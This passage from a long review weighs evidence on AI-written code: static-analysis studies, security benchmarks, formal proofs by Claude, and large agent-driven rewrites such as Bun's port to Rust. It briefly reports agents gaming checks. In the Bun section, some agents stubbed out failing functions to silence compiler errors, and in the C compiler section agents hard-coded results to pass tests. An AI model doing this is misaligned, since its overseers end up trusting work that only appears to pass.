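AI code had fewer alerts overall than human code, but about two-thirds of the difference came from unused values and code that never runs. These made up 51% of the human alerts and 45% of the AI ones. They tend to build up as people change a program, so the human code may have more of them because it is older. There was almost no overall difference in high-severity alerts, though AI code had more of them in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

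The Python and Java results are the opposite of those from paired functions, where AI code had more security findings. One likely reason is that Improta and colleagues tested raw model output, while Mao and colleagues studied code that a programmer had chosen, perhaps edited, and committed. Programmers who label a function as ChatGPT's work may also be more careful than most. The two groups also used different scanners.

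Clone detectors would miss a rewritten helper like the one in `find_user`, so the duplication result does not show that AI is good at reusing existing code.

### Later edits and reverts

Mao and colleagues also followed the code for 90 days after each commit. AI and human code differed little in the first week. After 30 and 90 days, AI code had received more edits from more people and was slightly more likely to have been followed by a commit that fixed something. A small share of the commits accounted for most of the extra work.

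The matching may have caused some of this difference. Mao and colleagues took the human code only from stable periods, when a project was near its final size and no longer changing quickly, but they did not restrict the AI code in this way. Code from stable periods gets fewer edits, whoever wrote it.

Records of signed agent commits make AI code look better. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. Agents also made fewer of the commits that came just before a person's bug fix in the same file than their share of all commits would predict. Claude Code made about a third of the expected number. However, this count covers only bugs that people fixed, so it misses mistakes that developers asked the agent to repair itself.

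### How many problems stay in the code

Liu and colleagues studied 302,579 signed AI commits in 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They ran static analysis on every changed file before and after each commit, and counted only new findings on lines the commit had changed. They then checked whether those findings remained in the project's latest version.

The AI commits introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells (such as unused variables or error handlers that hide every error), 6.0% were correctness problems, and 4.7% were security problems. The issues came from 9.1% of the commits, and those commits introduced more than 17 each on average. The share of commits with issues ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but developers may use these tools for different work.

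The AI commits also fixed 439,817 existing code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. In one Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that put a user-supplied table name directly into a database query. This was the same kind of SQL injection vulnerability as in `find_user`, and it stayed in the project for several weeks.

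Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The figure was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. Issues seem to either disappear soon after they appear or stay for a long time, because fewer of the oldest ones should have survived if developers had been fixing them steadily.

Liu and colleagues had no human commits to compare with, because they could not be sure that commits without an AI signature were written without AI. Human code also contains smells that nobody removes for years, so the 22.7% survival rate may be better or worse than the rate for human code. In a manual check, about 14% of the issues were false alarms and about 15% had the wrong survival label. An issue also counted as resolved if someone had deleted the whole file, which lowers the measured survival rate.

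### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied whole projects to avoid labelling individual commits. They looked at projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor users can store instructions for the agent in files in the project, and the researchers used the date these files first appeared as the adoption date. They found 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025.

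Projects that adopted Cursor may already have been growing faster than others, so He and colleagues built a comparison group. They estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and recent activity, including its stars, pull requests and active users. They then matched each adopter with non-adopters that had a similar probability and the same main programming language, which gave 1,380 comparison projects.

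He and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. Suppose an adopter goes from 1,000 static analysis warnings to 1,500, while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,150 over the same months. Without Cursor, the adopter would probably have had about 1,150 too, so the estimated effect is a 30% increase (1,500 ÷ 1,150 ≈ 1.30). They made this prediction for every adopter in every month, then averaged the differences between the predicted and actual values.

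| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. This gain in speed had disappeared after two months, but the warnings and the complexity remained.

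A project that produces more code will normally have more warnings, even if the code is no worse. He and colleagues therefore ran another analysis that accounted for the codebase's growth and the previous month's figures. In that analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. This suggests that most of the extra warnings came from writing more code, and that the code was also somewhat harder to follow. The evidence is not conclusive, because they also list codebase size among the controls in their first analysis, so the change in method may explain part of the difference.

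The comparison assumes that, without Cursor, the projects that adopted it would have developed in the same way as the similar projects. The two groups' trends before adoption were consistent with this. But a team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature, which would add warnings anyway. Many comparison projects probably used Copilot or ChatGPT too, so the study measures Cursor's effect relative to ordinary practice at the time, not to programming without AI.

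### Issues per pull request

The most widely quoted comparison is *Our new report* (2025) by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. It covers 470 open-source pull requests, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. The AI pull requests averaged 10.83 issues, about 1.7 times the 6.45 in the human ones. CodeRabbit's own software counted the issues, and the company uses the result to recommend its product. The company acknowledges that some of the pull requests it labelled human may contain AI code.

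CodeRabbit counts issues per pull request and mentions no adjustment for size, so larger AI pull requests could explain the whole gap. If they were 1.7 times as long as the human ones, both groups would have the same number of issues per line. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that AI-assisted commits tend to add more lines in more files than human ones. In a small sample from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. Mao and colleagues found smaller AI commits, but they identified AI code by searching for comments, which often mark a single function pasted from a chatbot.

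CodeRabbit also says that AI issues are more severe. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* gives the figures for every 100 pull requests:

| Issues per 100 pull requests | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 341 | 240 |
| Major | 447 | 257 |
| All | 1,083 | 645 |
| Critical or major, as a share of all | 73% | 77% |

AI pull requests had more issues at every severity level, but a slightly smaller share of their issues were rated critical or major than in human pull requests. Human pull requests averaged 2.4 critical issues each, which suggests that the software applies the "critical" rating loosely.

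Some of the differences between categories are too large for pull request size alone to explain easily. Readability issues were more than three times as common in AI pull requests, and unnecessary reading and writing of data was rare but about eight times as common. Spelling mistakes were more common in human pull requests.

### What goes wrong

Tufano and colleagues studied the kinds of mistake that developers blame on AI. They examined the 230 commits and 299 conversations, shared by developers on GitHub, in which ChatGPT apologised for an error. They also interviewed 20 users of AI coding tools. They sorted the problems into 87 types in eight categories. The table shows the six categories that concern how the code works or how developers build and maintain it.

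| Heading | Share of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 38.8% | Copilot updated a security library but invented the checksum used to verify the download |
| Errors that stop the code building or running | About 25% | ChatGPT kept calling functions that did not exist |
| Maintainability and readability | 11.8% | ChatGPT rewrote a component that the project already had |
| Configuration | 6.1% | ChatGPT repeatedly forgot the file listing the libraries a program needs |
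| Performance | 4.2% | A wrong setting made a tool scan the whole project |
| Testing | 4.0% | ChatGPT wrote tests for a function while guessing what it did, although it had written the function earlier |

The problems differed by source. Badly chosen algorithms came up 54 times in the conversations but only 7 times in the commits, probably because developers notice them before committing. Problems with tests came up 19 times in the conversations and 11 times in the interviews, but only twice in the commits. Repository records therefore leave out many of the mistakes that developers catch early.

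Where the cause was clear, Tufano and colleagues traced 116 problems to the model and 70 to the request, which had usually left out a requirement. This fits Lee's finding that agents do worse when requests are brief.

These figures don't show how often AI makes mistakes, because the researchers searched only for mistakes. They also had no human code to compare with. Of the 20 interviewees, eight said that many AI faults resemble human ones, and three compared them to the work of junior developers. Almost all the interviewees also described bugs they considered specific to AI. A common complaint was code that looks right but contains a subtle error.

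### Released software and outages

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools reaches users. They combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted interactive agents wrote 741% more lines of code, but opened only 65% more pull requests and published 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues think human work later in the process, such as review, limits how much of the extra code gets released.

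The study could measure quality only indirectly, through the ratings and downloads of new apps. In four app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown, although most of these marketplaces had many more new apps. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

Public evidence about outages is weaker. Tufano and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that internal Amazon material linked a series of serious outages partly to changes made with AI. Most other figures come from surveys, which record opinions. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of those leaders, 81% said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey cannot show how many outages these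 organisations would have had without AI.

### Tasks, teams, review and volume

Developers choose which work to give to AI. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits mentioned fixing a bug, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. Bug fixes start from code that already has a problem, so they may need further repair no matter who writes them. Mao and colleagues found that AI commits were less common in the month before a release. Developers may avoid AI when a mistake would be serious, which would make AI code look safer than it is.

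Different teams also adopt AI at different times. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) reports that the median pull request on its review platform grew from 73 to 157 lines between January 2025 and May 2026, while the median time to merge fell from 18.9 to 1.7 hours. Both trends came from new teams joining the platform, and they disappear when Kodus follows the same teams over time.

Review affects almost all the field evidence, because reviewers reject or correct some code before it is merged. The quality of merged code therefore depends on how carefully a team reviews it as well as on the model that wrote it. Because agents produce so much code, reviewers may have less time for each change. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use spent 91% more time on review, according to *93 of developers use ai coding tools.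 productivity hasnt moved*.

The same teams merged 98% more pull requests and had 9% more bugs, so bugs per pull request, taken at face value, fell by about 45%. By contrast, the software company Cortex found that incidents per pull request rose by about 23%, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*. Pull requests per author also rose by 20%, so incidents per author rose by nearly 50%. Neither result shows that AI was the cause, because the Faros teams chose to use AI heavily and Cortex compared different years. The number of problems per line or per change is the more useful measure for judging whether AI writes worse code than people, but a company deciding how many reviewers and support staff it needs also has to plan for the total.

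## Security tested by scenarios, attacks and proofs

The number of vulnerabilities in merged code depends partly on how carefully a team reviews it. Researchers can remove the effect of review by giving a model a task and checking its unedited code. Some run a scanner, which looks for code that resembles a known vulnerability. Others attack the running program. Proofs can rule out a whole class of faults for every input within stated limits. Few of these studies gave the same tasks to people, so a model's failure rate does not show that people would do better.

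### Tasks with a tempting insecure answer

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on GitHub Copilot and published it in 2022 as *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They wrote 89 unfinished programs that a programmer could easily complete in an insecure way. The `find_user` function would have fit this test, because an assistant that sees only its first line might write either the joined query or the safe placeholder. Copilot's suggestions produced 1,689 programs, about 40% of them vulnerable. According to The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026), Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable about 39% of the time, so a beginner who always accepted it would have been no safer.

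Like the percentages for Claude Opus 4.8 on issue-prone functions, the 40% does not describe ordinary code, because the researchers chose risky tasks.

Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for vulnerabilities, has repeated this kind of test on more than 100 models. It replaces part of an existing function with a comment describing the missing code, as ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* explains. The model fills the gap, and Veracode checks the result for a known flaw. The 80 tasks cover four programming languages and four types of vulnerability. In the first round, 45% of the results contained a vulnerability, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025).

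In Veracode's latest round of tests (*2026 GenAI Code Security Report*), the average model passed 56% of the security checks, barely more than the 55% in the first round, even though nearly all the code was now free of syntax errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%, and six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, and other models 51%. Specialised coding models did no better than general ones.

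A pass rate near 50% might suggest that the models are guessing, but the results for each type of vulnerability show otherwise:

| Type of vulnerability | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak encryption methods | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (a web page includes a visitor's text without making it harmless) | 15% |
| Log injection (a program copies an outsider's text into its records unchanged) | 12% |

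Models usually avoid the first two types of flaw and usually introduce the other two, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A test of only encryption and SQL injection would have given a pass rate of about 85%, compared with about 14% for a test of only the other two. The similarity between Pearce's 40% and Veracode's 44% is therefore probably a coincidence, and "two in five" is not a general rate for AI code.

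Veracode's averages are also hard to reconcile. It gives 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones, which cannot average to 56%. The figures presumably cover different sets of models, so the one-point change between rounds is weak evidence about whether security has improved. Veracode's measurements may still be right, but it has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need to scan AI code, and it chose the tasks and the flaws that counted.

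### Attacks on programs that work

Scanners flag some harmless code and miss vulnerabilities for which they have no rule. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, avoided both problems by running attacks written by security experts against the finished programs. They asked 11 models to write backends, the parts of websites and apps that run on a server and answer users' requests. Security matters especially for backends because strangers can send them any input.

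The benchmark has 28 applications, including a forum, a file search and a store for credit card numbers. Models must write each application in 14 frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for web programs, for a total of 392 tasks. The researchers first test whether each program does what it should, then attack it. It counts as secure only if it passes every test and every attack fails. The researchers also inspect the files and database that the program leaves behind, for example to see whether it stored passwords unprotected.

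OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, 60%, but only about 29% of its programs were both working and secure. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share that were both, 35%. The attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs. The true share of secure programs may be lower, since other attacks might succeed.

The framework mattered too. With less common or more complicated frameworks, such as Actix for Rust and Lumen for PHP, o1 wrote fewer working programs, and a larger share of the working ones were vulnerable. Companies with unusual software will therefore probably get worse results than the averages.

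*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that uses existing open-source projects instead of new applications. In each of its 200 tasks, a coding agent has to add a feature that a human programmer once added with a vulnerability, which the project later repaired. Tests then check whether the feature works and whether the vulnerability is present. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% of the agent's solutions worked, but only 10.5% both worked and were secure, so about five in six working solutions were vulnerable.

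The BaxBench and SusVibes figures come from models that were at least a year old by late 2026, and newer models may well do better. On issue-prone functions, however, Claude Opus 4.8's Python code still had more security findings than the human versions, which suggests that the problem remains. Those findings came from a scanner, and no attack confirmed them.

### Why the secure version is harder to get

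People rarely mention security when they ask for code. The requests in BaxBench describe what each application should do, and a model can meet every stated requirement with a vulnerable program. In the calculator task, a user sends an expression such as `2*(3+4)` as text, and the server returns 14. Many programming languages have a built-in command that runs any text as code. It gives the right answer in one line, but it would also run any other code a stranger sent. A secure calculator has to check that the text contains only arithmetic. Both programs return 14, so both pass ordinary tests.

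Vero and colleagues found that secure programs were on average 5.9% longer than vulnerable ones for the same task. The calculator was an extreme case, at 15.1%. Recognising that a check is needed therefore seems to be much harder than writing it.

Training data makes the insecure version more likely, because public code includes decades of passwords written directly into programs and SQL queries built by joining strings. The training data may also help explain Veracode's uneven results. Textbooks and library manuals have long warned against building queries this way, and the placeholder used instead is short and looks the same almost everywhere. Far fewer programmers clean the text they write to a log, so a model has seen fewer examples of it.

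Some vulnerabilities also depend on facts outside the function. Printing a customer's name on a web page is safe only if another part of the program has already made the text harmless, and a model given a single function lacks that information. A careful programmer in the same position would make the text harmless anyway or ask a colleague, but the model usually writes the simplest code that fits the request.

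### Asking for security

To see whether asking for secure code would help, Vero and colleagues ran their tasks again, first with a general reminder to follow security best practices and then with a detailed one that listed the vulnerabilities to avoid in each application.

The general reminder helped the reasoning models considerably but made no significant difference to the others. For some applications, such as the forum, reminders changed the results from mostly insecure to almost entirely secure. The models could evidently write those programs securely but had not done so unprompted.

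The detailed reminder gave every model its best combined score, but it also reduced the number of working programs. Extra security checks can reject valid requests or introduce new mistakes. The reminder is unrealistic, because a person who could list every likely vulnerability in advance would hardly need the model's help. Its results are best read as an upper limit on what a prompt alone can achieve.

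More precise requests improved security less than correctness. The researchers compared a plain description of each application with a formal specification that lists every request and response. With the specification, the share of programs that worked rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the three models tested, but the share that both worked and were secure rose by only 2 to 4 points. Describing a program's functions more precisely evidently gives the model little information about the security it needs.

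Reminders also seem to work less well in large existing projects. In SusVibes, requests that included hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem, but in Mousavi's study Copilot corrected nearly all the outdated encryption once the researchers asked for better security. Outdated encryption is easy to see in the code, whereas finding a missing check in a large project may require knowledge of several files. A security review after the code is written could therefore be worth the small effort, but it does not replace a reviewer who knows the system.

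### Comparisons with people

Veracode and Pearce did not report how people would do on their tasks. BaxBench has no human score either, although its developers used human solutions to improve the attacks. Studies of AI code quality often lack a human comparison. Of the 12 closely related studies that Improta and colleagues list, only four compare AI code directly with human code.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023) compared Copilot with human developers in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* They collected places in C and C++ projects where a programmer had introduced a vulnerability that someone later fixed, and had Copilot continue the code leading up to each one. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability about 33% of the time and the fix about 25% of the time. In the remaining 42% or so, it wrote something else. They concluded that Copilot was not as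 bad as human developers.

That conclusion is stronger than the design allows. The collection contained only places where a human had written a vulnerability, so the human failure rate was 100% by selection, and Copilot could only match it or do better. Programmers would look better than Copilot for the same reason if they were asked to fill in only places where Copilot had written a vulnerability. A fair comparison would also need places where the programmer wrote secure code, to count how often Copilot adds a vulnerability. The code classed as "something else" may also contain different vulnerabilities.

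SusVibes has the same bias, since each of its tasks once led a human programmer to write vulnerable code. An agent's 89.5% failure rate on these tasks therefore compares with 100% for the original programmers. The result still matters to anyone who hopes that agents will avoid the mistakes people make.

The randomised experiments compare AI and human code more fairly, although most are small. In Perry's study, no more than half of the participants without AI wrote a fully secure answer to any one task, so many of them would probably have failed Veracode's tests too. The surge in recorded vulnerabilities during 2026 also can't establish whether AI code is less secure, because it reflects better tools for finding flaws in both AI and human code.

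### Proofs that cover every input

Tests and attacks try particular inputs, and there are too many to try them all. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer that tried a billion each second would need almost 600 years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input. The engineer writes a specification, which states the property in a precise language, and then a proof that a small program can check step by step.

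For the two versions of `find_user`, one useful property to prove is that the text of the SQL query is the same for every email address. The proof is almost immediate for the version with the placeholder, because the function sets the query to a fixed piece of text and never changes it. No valid proof exists for the version that joins the address onto the query, because its query text changes with the address. The proof would cover addresses that no tester had thought of, but it would not show that the function returns the right customer, because the property concerns only the query's text.

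Real specifications often include limits. One example is lean-zip, a library that compresses data. Claude agents converted it from the older library zlib and proved it correct in the proof language Lean, with little human guidance, as Leo de Moura of the Lean project announced in early 2026. The blog kirancodes.me quotes one of the main theorems. Written as mathematics, it is:

decompress(compress(d, l)) = d, for every d smaller than 1 gigabyte and every compression level l

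In words, compressing data and then decompressing it always gives back the original, as long as the data is under the limit. The blogger then had another Claude agent spend a weekend trying to break the library. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs depend on.

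### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem.

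The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test already contains a useful definition of failure. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications that apply to all possible inputs, not just the ones tried. They covered 239 test programs.

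EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each entry point, that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs in the language of Rocq, a proof checker, and Rocq's small core program verified them. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because the core program rejects any proof with an invalid step.

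*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the total length of the proofs, which is more than any person could read. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Trying to prove a program safe also exposes its bugs, because a false claim cannot be proved. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The proof for a repaired library applies to the repaired version, so people running the old version do not benefit until they update.

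The project shows that AI can check software at a new scale, but because human programmers wrote most of the code, it provides little evidence on whether AI writes secure software. It does provide some indirect evidence about the human baseline, since hundreds of faults remained in public, widely used libraries that Google's machines had already tested extensively.

### What a proof leaves out

The 123 libraries may still contain vulnerabilities. Each proof covers one test program, so it gives no guarantee for library functions that the test never calls. It also assumes that the program has a fixed amount of memory and runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time. The proof doesn't cover faults that arise when several threads interfere with one another, or faults in hardware or in libraries that the program loads while running.

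A proof that a program never crashes also does not show that it keeps data secret. The insecure `find_user` could reveal an administrator's record without crashing. Specifications for what a program must keep secret are harder to write, because somebody has to decide who may see what, and an existing fuzz test does not contain that decision.

Claude also proved its claims about programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which run different machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 produced the proof with AI models and expert guidance. x86 is harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V, but a proof about it covers code that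 far more people run.

When proofs are easy to produce, the difficult work is writing the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of Anthropic's software packages into Lean, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, welcome the result but argue that it does not show the code is correct. A model that writes both the translation and the specification can misunderstand the program in the same way twice, and the proof would still pass. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, also warns that people mean very different things when they call a system "formally verified".

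Anthropic and Theorem reduced this risk by proving claims about the compiled program itself, so there was no separate translation of the source code to get wrong. They also took the specifications from tests that people had already written. They still had to trust their mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux.

One part of the project did involve new code. OpenNET describes an interpreter for a subset of Python, which AI wrote in the language Rust together with a proof that it follows Python's rules. The researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs through it and through standard Python, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The mismatches, fewer than a thousand, all involved known edge cases.

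## Large programs and long projects written by AI

Proofs and benchmarks mostly cover small pieces of code. In 2026 several engineers had AI agents write whole programs, some of them hundreds of thousands of lines long, and published accounts of the work. Researchers have also begun to test what happens to an agent's code when the agent has to keep extending it.

### Bun, from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, without AI, in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

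Sumner wanted to get rid of Bun's memory bugs. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, exactly once, and Bun kept leaking memory, or crashing because its code released memory twice or used it after release. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once.

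None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some agents dealt with these by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, rather than correcting the functions by hand, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Agents then worked through the failing tests. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they can run against either version. On Linux they make about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

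By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the old version did not have, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in this simplified example:

```
assert(addToGraph(file) == expected);           // Zig
debug_assert!(add_to_graph(file) == expected);  // Rust
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always runs its line, but Rust leaves the whole line out of the version that users receive. In that version the file never joined the list, which broke a feature that refreshes web pages during development. The feature still worked in the version that programmers use for debugging.

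The new version also fixes 128 bugs that the old one still has. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the new version's memory use ended at 609 MB and the old one's at 6,745 MB. Much of the improvement comes from Rust's automatic memory release, which human translators would have gained too, so it is better evidence about the two languages than about whether people or models write better code.

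About 4% of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler does not enforce all of its memory rules. Sumner expects this share to fall as the team cleans up the translation, which follows the Zig version closely so that its maintainers can still navigate the code. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 source files, most or all of them Bun's, inside the released program.

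### GitHub's Copilot agent

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a larger rewrite. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, led the move of the software behind Copilot's agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

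Sumner had replaced everything at once, but Toub replaced one component at a time. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) explains that the existing tests of the whole system ran against the new code throughout. For one component, 15 agent sessions worked on separate copies of the code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub published 135 releases during the work, and Toub estimated that it took $120,000 in AI use and about three weeks of his own time.

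GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and wrote the code that connects the new software to other programming languages. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the Rust version ran 3 to 6 times faster as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster when built into another program. These benchmarks do not measure how easy the code will be to maintain.

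Microsoft similarly switched its Copilot Cowork product from Python to Rust while customers were using it (Jaloza, 2026, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*).

### A C compiler without a program to translate

Bun and Copilot's agent already had a design that people had worked out over years. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a project in which agents had to make the design decisions too. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. After nearly 2,000 sessions, they had written 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that this took two weeks with minimal supervision.

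The compiler had faults that Carlini could not get the agents to fix. For example, it cannot produce the 16-bit code that a PC uses at the beginning of startup.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He was impressed that the agents had kept a system with many parts coherent, and he thought the result was competent in a textbook way. But he found that they had aimed more at passing the tests than at building general solutions. According to Ben's Bites' *Claude's C Compiler shows AI elevates the role of human judgment*, the compiler also closely follows the design of LLVM and its rival GCC, and hard-codes some things to pass tests. The agents had no internet access, but public code of the kind that models train on includes both compilers, so describing the compiler as written "from scratch" needs some qualification.

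The three projects had similar costs per line:

| Project | Rust code | Time | AI cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | About 780,000 lines | 11 days | $165,000 | $0.21 |
| Copilot's agent | Over 800,000 lines | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | $0.15 |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | $20,000 | $0.20 |

These costs leave out the engineers' pay. They also leave out later repairs, which for Bun included 11 rounds of security review.

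### An answer to check against, and an expert

In each project the agents could check whether their code was correct. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as the specification. A new product has no such specification, since its designers often discover what it should do by trying things out. The C compiler was not a rewrite, but C has a published standard, and anyone can check a compiler by compiling existing software and running it. A reader's notes on the project, *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, conclude that the method works only if the automatic checks are nearly perfect.

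A smaller project, vinext, supports the same conclusion. *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* describes how one engineer spent about a week and $1,100 on Claude to reproduce 94% of the programming interface of Next.js, a popular framework for websites. The project's own account lists four conditions for its success, including a well-specified target.

Even a very large test suite leaves gaps. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the Zig version had room for 8.4 million of them. An agent put a temporary value in the Rust version, which cut the limit to 270,272. The tests still passed because none of them used that many names, but Bun crashed on some real projects that did. According to Engineer's Codex, agents doing a rewrite are most likely to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down.

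The other common factor is an expert engineer. Sumner had written the original Bun and could tell when an agent's shortcut was a bad one. Carlini spent his effort on the tests and surrounding software that let the agents work without him. Nobody has reported giving the same agents and budget to a beginner, so it is hard to say how much the engineer's expertise contributed to each result.

### Missing failures and missing control groups

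The published cases show what is possible, but not how often such projects succeed, because people have less reason to publish failures. Sumner did not expect the port to work and had set aside a week to try it. If it had failed, he could have deleted the attempt and would have had little reason to write about it. Companies have even less reason to publicise a failed rewrite, particularly when they sell the AI that failed. Anthropic employed both Sumner and Carlini, and GitHub sells Copilot.

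The time that human engineers would have needed is an estimate. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and Toub thinks a whole team would have needed a year or two. Both are well placed to judge, but developers in an earlier METR trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Neither estimate covers quality, and a human team might have introduced fewer than 19 new faults in Bun or many more.

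### Programs that keep growing

A rewrite is finished when the new program does what the old one did. Ordinary software has no such endpoint because users keep asking for more, and each change has to fit the code left by earlier changes.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 programming problems that arrive in stages, 196 in all. At each stage, the agent receives its own code from the previous stage and a description of what the program must now do. It does not see the tests or the conversation in which it wrote the earlier code, and it can organise the program however it likes.

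In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or simple patterns.
2. Also handle JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code.
4. Fix some of the matches automatically.
5. Also handle Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the program at stage 1 has to rework it at stages 2 and 5, while one that keeps the code for each language in one place only has to add more languages.

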